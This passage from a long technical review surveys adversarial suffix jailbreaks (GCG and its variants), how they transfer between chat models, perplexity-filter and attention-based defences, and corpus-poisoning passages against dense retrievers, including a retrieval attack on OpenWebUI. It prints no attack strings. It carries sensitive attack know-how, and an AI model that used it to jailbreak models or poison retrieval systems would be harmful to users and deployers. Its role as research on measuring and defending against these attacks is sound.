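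The outcome also depended on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same starting text, the gap between the best and worst final activation was typically 20% of the highest activation known from ordinary text. The greedy search can settle on a suffix that no single swap improves much, even when a far better one exists.

In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 text optimisers, giving each the same amount of compute, about enough for one original GCG run. They attacked four open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B), using 15 harmful requests and three random starts for each. For every run they ranked the optimisers by the lowest loss reached, then averaged the ranks. Average ranks had to differ by more than 1.48 to be statistically distinguishable.

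PAL had the best average rank, about 3, followed by MAC at about 3.5 and GCG at about 4.5. PAL and MAC are both variants of GCG, but only PAL was significantly better than it. PAL slightly changes how GCG samples candidates, and MAC adds momentum, as Dong and colleagues had done for images. HotFlip was significantly worse than every other method, which confirms the value of checking exact losses. GBDA and PEZ also did poorly, so a lack of computing power does not fully explain their failure in the 2023 tests.

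RAL is a version of PAL that picks its shortlist of candidates using random numbers instead of the gradient. It still runs the model on each candidate and keeps the best. RAL's average rank was about 5, statistically indistinguishable from GCG's, so most of GCG's success in this setting must come from testing many candidates exactly. RAL tests only 32 candidates per step, compared with GCG's 512, so it can take roughly 16 times as many steps with the same compute, which may make up for its poorer shortlists.

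The gradient is of some use, since PAL ranked about two places above RAL, but this comparison is also imperfect because PAL tested 128 candidates per step. RAL also needs the model's probabilities for the target opening, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

A low loss usually meant a successful attack. Ranking the optimisers by how harmful the replies were gave nearly the same order as ranking them by loss, with a correlation of 0.90. But the standard opening also limited success. In a separate test on Gemma-3-12B, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept MAC as the optimiser and replaced the opening with the start of a real reply from a version of the same model whose refusals had been disabled. This raised the suffixes' median success on unseen requests by more than half. A prompt template handwritten by other researchers did better than any change to the loss or the opening, and it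 kept most of its success when a row of exclamation marks replaced the optimised suffix.

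## How suffixes fare on models they were not optimised on

Another model receives a suffix as ordinary text and may split it into different tokens, so a string found by searching one model's vocabulary might do nothing on another. However, Zou and colleagues cite a study of three-token prompts that made GPT-2, a small early language model, produce toxic text. About half of those prompts also worked on davinci-002, a larger OpenAI model. Zou and colleagues wanted to know whether suffixes would also transfer between chat models trained to refuse harmful requests.

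### The 2023 transfer test

The researchers made three suffixes with GCG. They optimised two on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, using different random seeds, and the third on those two models plus Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. All three suffixes targeted the same 25 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the version of each with the lowest loss after 500 steps. They then added the suffixes to 388 other requests and sent these to commercial models of the time, again counting any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. The table gives success rates in percent.

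| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
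| Success with any of these four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests without any attack, and with 13.1% when told how to begin its answer. The suffix optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco raised compliance by only 16 percentage points over that instruction on GPT-4, compared with about 42 on GPT-3.5 and 38 on Claude 1. The table has no control with random tokens, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the optimisation rather than from adding any odd string.

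Unlike the rows above it, the last row counts a request as a success if at least one of the four suffixes worked, which was true of 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5. An attacker would have to read the model's replies to find out which suffix had worked. A single suffix fixed in advance succeeded on 47.4% of requests, and a longer one made by joining suffixes together succeeded on 79.6%. But joining them cut the success rate on PaLM-2 by more than half, and GPT-4 more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification.

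PaLM-2 also had more chances to fail. Zou and colleagues set the GPT and Claude models to reply as predictably as possible, but sampled eight replies from PaLM-2 for each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any reply complied. If every request had the same chance of success, a success rate of about 5.4% per reply would produce the 36.1% in the table.

Some success rates differ between the paper's text and its table. One passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%, and the introduction gives a maximum of 84% for the two models. The discrepancy matters most for GPT-4, because the attack worked on more than half of the requests according to the passage but fewer than half according to the table.

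The researchers also tried the suffixes on open models. The best of the three suffixes worked almost every time on several of these models, but ChatGLM-6B was clearly more resistant. Pythia-12B nearly always complied, but it did so just as often when told to start with "Sure, here's", so its result is weak evidence of the suffixes' effect.

All these rates are for models from 2023. Zou and colleagues told the companies about their results before publishing, and expected the examples in the paper to stop working soon.

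### Overfitting and a shared teacher

Zou and colleagues tracked transfer during the run on the four Vicuna and Guanaco models. Success on the victims rose in the first half of the run, while the loss fell steeply, then began to drop in the second half as the loss levelled off. Images optimised on CLIP models showed a similar peak. In both cases, the search probably first finds inputs that affect many models, then starts to exploit details of its source models. All four language models were versions of LLaMA, so they shared many of those details, and adding up their losses could not filter them out.

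This evidence comes from a single run. It also suggests that the rates in the table could have been higher, because the researchers kept the suffix with the lowest loss, and a suffix from earlier in the optimisation would probably have transferred better.

They also point to training data as a possible reason the Vicuna suffixes did so much better on GPT-3.5 than on either Claude model. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned LLaMA on conversations with ChatGPT, which made Vicuna partly a copy of GPT-3.5. It may therefore have been an accidental version of the substitutes that Papernot and colleagues trained on a victim model's answers.

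This explanation fits the other columns less well. The better Vicuna suffix did as well on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5, and nearly as well on PaLM-2, though with eight tries there. Adding Guanaco to the source models raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4. With only one or two suffixes per row, differences like these could be due to chance in the search.

As a direct test, Zou and colleagues proposed training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether transfer to the originals improved. In the one such result they report, suffixes optimised on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred better, on average, than suffixes from their other sources. But that average covers a whole set of victim models, so the copies of Claude may have been better sources in general.

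Some of the transfer may occur simply because suffixes can contain readable instructions. One suffix contained a phrase that roughly asked the model to repeat the first sentence and begin with "Sure". Any model that understands English could follow such an instruction, whatever its parameters. Zou and colleagues had the impression that optimising on more prompts and models made suffixes more readable, but other suffixes had little recognisable meaning.

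Some failures may have had nothing to do with the model, because Claude's chat interface seemed to have a separate filter that blocked certain requests before they reached the model. A low success rate on a commercial service can therefore reflect the software around the model as well as the model's resistance.

### Filtering out unreadable text

Because most suffixes look like gibberish, a program can try to detect them before the model answers. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, using perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt of n tokens, it is

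exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30. Ordinary sentences are fairly predictable, so they have low perplexity, while a string of unrelated tokens has very high perplexity. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a set threshold.

A long request can hide a suffix from this test. Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens and a perplexity of 5,000, and the request before it has a perplexity of 30. If the request has 15 tokens, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 560 and stands out. If the request has 200 tokens, the prompt's perplexity is only about 48. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a version that measures short stretches of the prompt separately, so that a long request cannot dilute the suffix's effect on the measurement.

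Both versions of the perplexity filter caught every GCG suffix tested. It was also hard to find suffixes with GCG that had low perplexity and still worked. However, the filter rejected about one in ten harmless prompts from a general test set, which is too many for most services. Jain and colleagues suggested using the filter to select prompts for closer checks. Zou and colleagues were more pessimistic about detectors, because attackers in image recognition had learned to fool the detector and the classifier together.

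A perplexity filter works equally well against suffixes optimised on the victim model and those optimised on another model. It reduces the risk from transfer, but the models' weaknesses remain just as similar.

### Suffixes that did not transfer

Three suffixes are too few to show how often a new one will transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the experiment more systematically in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They optimised three suffixes on each of the three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had considered (Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos), then tested the suffixes on 13 open models.

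The researchers measured how many percentage points the share of harmful replies rose when they added the suffix to a request, counting any fall as zero. They used Llama-Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, to classify the replies. They tested the same 25 requests they had used for optimisation, which should have made success easier than in the earlier study.

The suffixes from two of the three source sets worked to some extent on MPT-7B-Chat, and those made only on Vicuna models also worked on Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β the average gain was zero.

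Meade and colleagues connect this difference to how the models were trained to refuse. The Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling models had undergone preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer that people or another model prefer. The other models had undergone only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. OpenChat-3.5-7B was an exception because it resisted the suffixes without preference optimisation.

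They next used the six preference-optimised models as sources, singly and in pairs. These suffixes did not transfer consistently either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat. Many did not work even on the models they were optimised on. Suffixes made on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised harmful replies from that model by an average of only 4 points.

In a further experiment, Meade and colleagues found that a model could learn to refuse harmful requests from another model's answers without becoming nearly as hard to attack. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Over five sets of harmful requests, the resulting model complied an average of 0.2% of the time, while the chat model never did. Yet GCG broke the fine-tuned copy within the first few steps, while the chat model was much harder to attack.

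This complicates the explanation based on Vicuna's training. A model that imitates another model's answers can have weaknesses that the original lacks, and a search for suffixes on the copy will find those weaknesses too. Whether a suffix also works on the original depends on how much the two models share beyond their refusals.

### Reconciling the two studies

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little to GPT-4, though they do not reject the earlier measurements. They claim that most GCG runs do not produce a suffix that works on most other models, but they do not rule out that some suffix could transfer to a preference-optimised model.

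The studies conflict partly because they report their results differently. If three suffixes succeed on 0%, 0% and 60% of requests to a victim model, Meade and colleagues would report the average, 20%. For open models, Zou and colleagues reported the rate of the best suffix, which here would be 60%. For commercial models, they also counted a request as a success if any suffix worked. The best suffix's rate is enough to show that a weakness exists, but the average is needed to estimate how likely an attacker is to find it in one attempt.

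The judges may also have differed in strictness. According to Meade and colleagues, the earlier study checked replies for standard refusal phrases. A reply that begins "Sure, here is" but contains nothing harmful would count as a success under that check, but should not under Llama-Guard. Zou and colleagues themselves describe a looser standard, with some human judgement.

The failures on Llama 2 have two different explanations. Two of the three suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat failed on that model for every request they were optimised for, so testing them on other models could reveal little about transfer. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and more time might have produced better suffixes. The suffixes optimised on Vicuna, which GCG breaks easily, did fail to transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, where their average success rate was zero.

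Preference optimisation alone cannot explain which victim models resist the suffixes. OpenAI had used it for GPT-3.5, and both studies found that suffixes transferred to that model. The Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models also differ from the others in developer, data and amount of safety training, and the comparison does not separate these factors. To isolate the effect of the training method, a study would need versions of one model that differ only in that method.

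Meade and colleagues give commercial models less weight because a company can change a model or add a filter without announcing it. Such changes could explain why they found little transfer to GPT-4 a year after Zou and colleagues reported rates of 29% and higher.

### Transfer between models with similar representations

Later researchers looked for properties of two models that would predict transfer between them. One candidate is similarity between their representations, the vectors that a model computes for a text in its intermediate layers. Two models may use vectors of different lengths, so researchers compare how the vectors for the same set of prompts are arranged in each model.

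Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. They took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt and model, the 100 other prompts with the closest vectors. If G and G′ are the two models' sets of neighbour links, their similarity is

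|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

For example, if the models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

Angell and colleagues then tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests, sampling ten replies from every model each time. They measured a jailbreak's strength on the source model by the average harmfulness score of the ten replies, and counted it as a success on the victim model if the most harmful reply scored at least 0.5 out of 1. For each pair of models, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen success on the victim had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen failure. A probability of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success on the victim no better than guessing.

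No pair of very similar models had a low value. Some dissimilar pairs had high values, so similarity was not necessary for good prediction. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This measure reflects which attacks two models are likely to share, not how often attacks succeed. If only 1% of the jailbreaks worked on the victim, but those were the strongest ones on the source, the value would still be a perfect 1. The jailbreaks included role play, rare languages and encoded text as well as suffixes, and suffixes may behave differently from the rest.

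To increase the similarity, Angell and colleagues then trained the source on the victim's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, in three pairs of models from different families. They mixed in some of the source's own refusals so that it would still refuse harmful requests. The training made the two models' representations more similar, and jailbreaks then transferred better from the source to the victim, including new attacks optimised on the retrained source.

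That experiment is close to the test Zou and colleagues had proposed for copies of Claude and GPT-4, and it supports their suspicion about Vicuna. Imitating harmless answers was enough to increase transfer, so the source did not need examples of the victim failing. The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the training may have changed more than the representations. For example, the source could have learned how the victim interprets instructions or starts an answer.

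### When similarity predicts less transfer

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), which studied only GCG, found a less regular pattern. It used centred kernel alignment to measure the similarity between models on harmful prompts. This method calculates how similar the vectors for each pair of prompts are within each model, then how closely the two models' patterns of similarity match. A value of 1 means that the patterns match fully.

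Similarity and transfer success had a rank correlation of +0.91 between models of the same family and −0.34 between models of different families. Three other measures of similarity also correlated positively with transfer success within families (+0.57 to +0.74) and negatively across them (−0.30 to −0.69). These figures come from 13 models, after the researchers excluded outliers.

The abstract's description of transfer as aligned with shared representations holds only within model families. Even within a family, models may share training data, design and a tokenizer, any of which could cause both the similarity and the transfer. Across families, greater similarity went with less transfer, and someone attacking a commercial model is usually working across families.

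The two studies may disagree because they measure different things. A success rate depends heavily on how vulnerable the victim is to attacks in general. If the weakest victims have unusual representations, attacks will often succeed between dissimilar models. Angell and colleagues' measure largely removes this effect because it depends only on whether the source ranks the attacks correctly. Neither study establishes this explanation.

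Wertheizer and colleagues also tried to reduce transfer by making models less alike. They trained a small set of additional weights to push a model's representations away from those of another model. They tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 GCG prompts from each of 20 sources. Transfer fell most for Mistral-7B, from 36% to 1.1%, and ended at or below 1.1% for the other four.

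The drop does not prove that similarity was the cause, because the training also pushed harmful prompts towards a direction associated with refusal, and for some models it included examples of refusals. The training reduced the success of direct attacks in 21 of 25 combinations of model and attack, so it made the models harder to attack in general. Pushing the representations apart was enough to stop nearly all the attacks. When used alone at full strength, however, it also damaged answers to harmless prompts, and a model that no longer answers properly will also fail to give harmful instructions.

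The results on undefended models are more recent, and their transfer rates vary widely. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, suffixes from five sources succeeded on Mistral 11.8% of the time, a third of the rate in the main test. The average over all five models was 5.3%. The target models are fairly small open models released in 2023 and 2024, so these rates don't show how well suffixes transfer to the commercial models of late 2026.

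### How a suffix suppresses refusal

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) studied what a suffix does inside a victim model, which similarity between models does not explain. It used a "refusal direction", which is a model's average internal vector for harmful prompts minus its average for harmless ones. Earlier researchers had shown that adding this direction to a model's internal vectors makes the model refuse harmless requests, and that removing it makes the model refuse less.

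Ball and colleagues split the effect of a suffix into two parts. The push is how far the suffix moves the request's vector away from refusal, and the orthogonal shift is how far it moves the vector at right angles to the refusal direction. If the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a suffix moves a request's vector from (4, 1) to (1, 3), the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 2.

One study ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models: Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. It then tested each model's 10,000 suffixes on the 99 requests each suffix had not been optimised for, giving 990,000 combinations per model. In all four models, a suffix with a larger push was more likely to work. With the other factors at their average, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 and about 37 in Llama 2.

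Success also depended on the request. In Vicuna, how strongly a request pointed towards refusal before the attack predicted success even better than how far the suffix pushed the model away from refusal. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success. A suffix made for one request can therefore work on an unrelated one, as long as it moves the model far enough from refusal.

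Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models only on Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than the other way round. Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to fool with its own suffixes, which may explain much of the difference. A one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of successful transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen by 3.8. So few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 that none of the factors significantly predicted success.

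They also tested whether the push away from refusal was a cause of success. When they changed GCG's loss to favour a larger push on Llama 3.2, the average success rate across 20 requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings. An increase was expected, but this one is small, and Llama 3.2 was both the source and the victim. The push describes what a working suffix achieves, but it doesn't explain why a suffix found on Llama 3.2 should have the same effect in Qwen, which has a different vocabulary and parameters.

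### Suffixes that dominate attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced how the suffix reaches the part of the model that determines its answer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the answer begins. The model computes its first word from the last of these tokens, so a suffix can change that word only by affecting how the model processes these tokens.

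The researchers optimised 1,200 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the fixed tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all of them failed. Copying the attention output at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones made most of the failed attacks succeed.

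They measured the suffix's share of this influence with a dominance score. If t is the total attention output at the last fixed token and c is the part that comes from the suffix, the score is

(c · t) / ‖t‖²

The scores of all parts of the prompt add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other added text, including jailbreaks written by people, while the harmful request lost most of its influence. Suffixes may push the model away from refusal by leaving it with less information about the harmful request when it begins its answer.

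Across 350 suffixes, those with higher scores also worked on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. The pattern also held among attacks that had ended in refusal, so it was not merely a by-product of success. But the correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained. It also covers only transfer between requests to one model, so a suffix that dominates attention in Gemma could still have little influence in Llama.

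A defence provides the strongest hint that several models share the mechanism. Ben-Tov and colleagues found the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the fixed tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. On sets of attacks with an original success rate of 60%, the rate fell to 9% for Gemma-2-2B, 16% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about 2 percentage points. GCG suffixes therefore seem to depend on the same mechanism in models from three developers, although the researchers made separate suffixes for each model and did not test whether one suffix could exploit it in all three.

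## Adversarial passages and their test on other retrievers

Attackers who poison a search collection use much the same token search as those who write jailbreak suffixes, but instead of a forbidden reply they want a passage that ranks highly for questions other people will ask later. Zhong and colleagues established this kind of attack in 2023. Their passages worked very well on some retrievers and kept working on new questions and new collections, but they almost never worked on a retriever other than the one they were built for.

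### Building an adversarial passage

The attacker begins with sample queries, such as the 132,803 training questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of questions with answers in Wikipedia. No single passage can resemble all of them, so the attacker sorts them into groups with k-means clustering. This method assigns each query embedding to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. The attacker then makes one passage for each group. For a group Q, the search looks for the passage a that solves

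maximise (1/|Q|) · Σ E_q(q) · E_p(a), summed over the queries q in Q

E_q and E_p are again the query and passage encoders. Averaging the query embeddings and then taking one dot product gives the same result as averaging the separate dot products, so the objective can also be written q̄ · E_p(a), where q̄ is the average embedding of the group's queries. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, used this shortcut to cut the time to generate one passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware.

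The search starts from a random real passage, 50 tokens long, and then works much like AutoPrompt. At each of 5,000 steps, it uses HotFlip's token gradient to shortlist 100 replacements at one random position and keeps the one with the highest exact similarity on a batch of 64 queries. The search doesn't need a real passage to start from. When Zhong and colleagues started from 50 blank tokens instead, the success rate of ten passages on one retriever fell only from 98.1% to 95.8%.

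The resulting passages are gibberish with some words related to the topic. A passage for a group of questions about basketball, for example, contained "rookie", "bulls" and "baskets". The attacker then adds the passages to the collection, without changing the retriever, its training data or anyone's query.

### Success on the retriever under attack

Zhong and colleagues attacked five retrievers. Contriever was trained on unlabelled text, and Contriever-ms is the same model trained further on MS MARCO, a large set of web searches. DPR-nq is Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever trained only on Natural Questions, and DPR-mul is a version trained on several datasets. ANCE, like DPR, was trained on questions paired with relevant passages.

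The table gives top-20 success rates in percent on the 3,452 test questions of Natural Questions, none of which the attacker had used. The collection holds about 2.7 million passages. The last column comes from Li and colleagues, who reran the original code.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | 50 passages, repeat run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
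| Contriever-ms | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 | 96.0 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 7.0 |

A single adversarial passage in a collection of 2.7 million appeared in Contriever's top 20 results for 84.2% of questions, while 50 passages reached the top 20 for only 18.8% of questions on DPR-nq. Adding more passages raised the rate on every retriever, to at least 50% with 500 passages, which is less than 0.02% of the collection.

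Li and colleagues' repeat run put the five retrievers in the same order, but some of the rates differed considerably from the original ones. They differed most for one passage on Contriever-ms, where Li and colleagues found an average of 48.4% over five random seeds instead of 0.5%. They suspect a typing error in the original. The rates for 50 passages come from single runs, so the drop from 18.8% to 7.0% on DPR-nq may be partly due to chance in the search.

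### Why Contriever is so easy to fool

All of these retrievers score a passage by a dot product, which depends on the length of the passage's embedding as well as its direction:

E_q(q) · E_p(p) = ‖E_q(q)‖ · ‖E_p(p)‖ · cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the query's embedding and the passage's. The length of the query's embedding is the same for every passage, so it does not affect the ranking. But a longer passage embedding gives the passage a higher score for every query where θ is less than 90°.

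Suppose two unrelated queries have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has a relevant passage with the same embedding as the query. Under dot-product scoring, each relevant passage scores 1 on its query. An adversarial passage at (2, 2) scores 2 on both queries and outranks both relevant passages. A retriever that used cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, would give the adversarial passage 0.71 on each query and rank it below the relevant passage, which would still score 1.

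Li and colleagues measured this effect with a version of the attack that needs no sample queries and targets the average embedding of the collection's passages. On ArguAna, a collection of debating arguments, the adversarial passages for Contriever had an embedding length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. At five times the usual length, a passage with a cosine of 0.2 to a query scores as high as an ordinary passage with a cosine of 1. Adding adversarial passages equal to 0.01% of the collection, about one passage for ArguAna, gave a top-20 success rate above 80%.

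The same attack on Dragon+, a more recent retriever, raised the vector length only from 65.65 to 70.87 and had very little effect. Dragon+ also uses a dot product, so a dot product alone does not make a retriever vulnerable. The attacker also needs to find text that the encoder turns into a long vector, and some encoders seem to produce vectors of nearly constant length.

Contriever's weakness depends heavily on embedding length, as a simple defence confirms. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length of every passage embedding at 1.75, the success rate of 50 adversarial passages fell from 99.4% to 0.6%. The share of questions for which Contriever found a correct passage in its first 20 results fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%.

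### A stronger search

Low rates on retrievers such as DPR could mean that few adversarial passages exist, or that the search is poor at finding them. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested a much better search on nine retrievers. Their method, GASLITE, follows the same objective with three changes:

- It averages the gradient over 50 randomly altered copies of the text, which gives a more reliable shortlist.
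- It changes up to 20 positions for each gradient it computes, testing candidates exactly at each position.
- It discards any candidate whose tokens would change if someone wrote them out as text and split the text again.

The third change corrects a flaw in earlier tests. An attacker can add only text to a collection, rather than tokens, and the retriever may split that text into different tokens from the ones the search chose. Removing any one of the three changes lowered success by 5% to 16% of its original value.

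Each GASLITE passage begins with a fixed message that the attacker wants people to read, followed by 100 optimised tokens. In the easiest test, where the attacker knows the exact query and makes one passage for it, GASLITE's passage ranked first for all 50 queries on all nine retrievers. The message alone never reached the top ten. In the same test, passages from Zhong and colleagues' search reached the top ten for every query on four retrievers, but for only 27% of queries on GTR-T5 and 35% on E5. Much of that shortfall came from text that split into different tokens from the ones the search had chosen.

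A more realistic attacker knows the topic of the queries but not their wording. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight topics, such as vaccines, mortgages and Harry Potter. For each topic, they optimised ten passages on half of the related MS MARCO queries and tested them on the other half. On six of the nine retrievers, ten passages among 8.8 million reached the top ten results for more than half of the unseen queries on average. On Contriever, one passage was enough to do this for all of them.

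The attacks succeeded much less often when the queries could be about anything. With 100 passages, GASLITE got a passage into the top ten results for 5% to 20% of queries on most retrievers, while the older search stayed below 6%. This is partly because the embeddings of such varied queries point in many directions, and each passage has only one embedding.

Dot-product retrievers were generally more vulnerable here too, though not all of them were. A GASLITE passage aimed at one query scored more than seven times as high as the bare message on Contriever, but only 3% higher on ANCE. Ben-Tov and Sharif warn that earlier researchers relied heavily on Contriever, and that its results are a poor guide to how other retrievers respond.

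### New questions and new collections

A passage can generalise to questions that the attacker never saw, perhaps in a collection on another subject, or to a retriever that the attacker never used. The success rates above are for unseen questions from the same dataset as the training questions. Zhong and colleagues also put 50 passages optimised on Natural Questions into eight other collections, keeping Contriever as the retriever.

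| Collection | Passages in it | Top-20 success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions on Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 100.0 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 5.4 million | 97.9 |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 522,000 | 97.2 |
| MS MARCO (web search) | 8.8 million | 95.3 |
| FiQA (finance) | 57,000 | 94.1 |
| TREC-COVID (medical papers) | 171,000 | 90.0 |
| SCIDOCS (scientific citations) | 25,000 | 76.1 |
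| ArguAna (arguments) | 8,600 | 69.6 |

The two lowest rates come from the two smallest collections, where an adversarial passage competes with the fewest other passages. The kind of query probably matters more than collection size. ArguAna queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words, while Natural Questions queries have about nine.

To test whether similarity between the datasets' questions explains the transfer, Zhong and colleagues inserted, for each test query, only the passage made for the nearest group of training questions. Success fell from 99.4% to 94.2% on Natural Questions itself, but from 76.1% to 28.6% on SCIDOCS. Most successes on SCIDOCS therefore depended on passages made for other groups of questions, as expected if long embeddings raise a passage's ranking for nearly any query.

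GASLITE's passages also transferred to other datasets on the retrievers that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested, most strongly to collections on a narrow subject. In one demonstration, they reused ten passages about Harry Potter, optimised on MS MARCO queries, against OpenWebUI, a chat program that retrieves text from a user's documents and adds it to a language model's prompt. They hid the passages in the text of the seven novels. Although OpenWebUI split the books in its own way, at least one adversarial passage was among the three pieces retrieved for 65% of new questions about Harry. Without the optimised tokens, the attacker's message was retrieved for only 5%.

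In another test they promoted an invented phone brand against competing brands. Some of the competitors' promotional passages were real advertisements, and a language model wrote the rest. Ten plain copies of the invented brand's advertisement never reached the top ten results, but ten optimised versions did for 76.2% of unseen queries, so the improvement came from the optimised tokens.

Neither demonstration needed transfer between retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif had optimised the passages on MiniLM, the public retriever that OpenWebUI uses by default. An attacker who can find out which public retriever a product uses can prepare passages on an identical copy. Transfer matters when the product's retriever is private or the attacker guesses the wrong retriever.

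### The same passages on a different retriever

Zhong and colleagues also tested transfer between retrievers and found almost none. Fewer than 0.5% of queries returned an adversarial passage when the models were similar, such as Contriever and Contriever-ms, and none did when the models came from different families.

The result for Contriever and Contriever-ms is more surprising, because Contriever-ms is Contriever after some further training. The attack works well on each model when the attacker optimises on it directly, so the further training evidently left Contriever-ms open to the same kind of attack but not to the passages optimised on Contriever.

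They also tested Contriever's passages on BM25, a keyword method that scores a passage by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight. Again, no query retrieved any of them. But BM25 is a poor test of transfer, because passages optimised for BM25 itself also failed. The optimisation produced a passage of 50 copies of the word "what", which ranks below text that contains a question's rarer words.

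Li and colleagues repeated the transfer test with seven retrievers, adding Dragon+ and TAS-B to the original five. They optimised 10 or 50 passages on each retriever with Natural Questions, making separate sets with the original code and with their faster version. They inserted each set into the collection and searched the collection with all seven retrievers, which gives 42 pairs with a different source and victim.

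Most of these pairs had a success rate of 0.0%, and the few exceptions had very low rates. With 3,452 test questions, a rate that rounds to 0.0% means at most one question returned an adversarial passage. The results on MS MARCO were similar. The retrievers included two closely related pairs, Contriever with Contriever-ms and DPR-nq with DPR-mul, so even a shared design and partly shared training produced little or no transfer.

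### Which zeros are informative

A transfer rate of zero is more informative when the passages worked well on their own retriever. In the repeat run of the original attack, ten passages optimised on DPR-nq succeeded on that retriever for only 1.3% of questions. If a tenth of that success had transferred to another retriever, the rate would have been 0.13%, or four or five questions, which is hard to distinguish from zero. For 50 passages optimised on Contriever, a tenth of the original success would be almost 10%, or more than 340 questions. Transfer on that scale would have been obvious, and Li and colleagues did not see it.

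Most of the evidence about transfer therefore comes from the matrix rows for Contriever and Contriever-ms. The rows for the DPR models mainly reflect an attack that was already weak on the models it was built against. Averaging all 42 pairs into one transfer rate would mix failures to transfer with failures of the original attack. Jailbreak suffixes posed the same problem, since some failed even on the model used to produce them.

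The most convincing zero success rates on other retrievers come from passages made for Contriever, which is also the least typical source model. These passages succeed on Contriever largely because their embeddings have large norms, and another encoder may not give the same text a large norm. Their failure to transfer is therefore good evidence about passages that rely on norm, but weaker evidence about passages that rely on the direction of their embeddings, as they must when the retriever uses cosine similarity.

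A success rate of zero also doesn't show how close a passage came to being retrieved, or whether the optimisation moved it up the other retriever's ranking at all. In a collection of 2.7 million passages, one ranked 21st and one ranked last both count as failures at k = 20. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report the ranks of the passages that failed.

### Retrievers built on large language models

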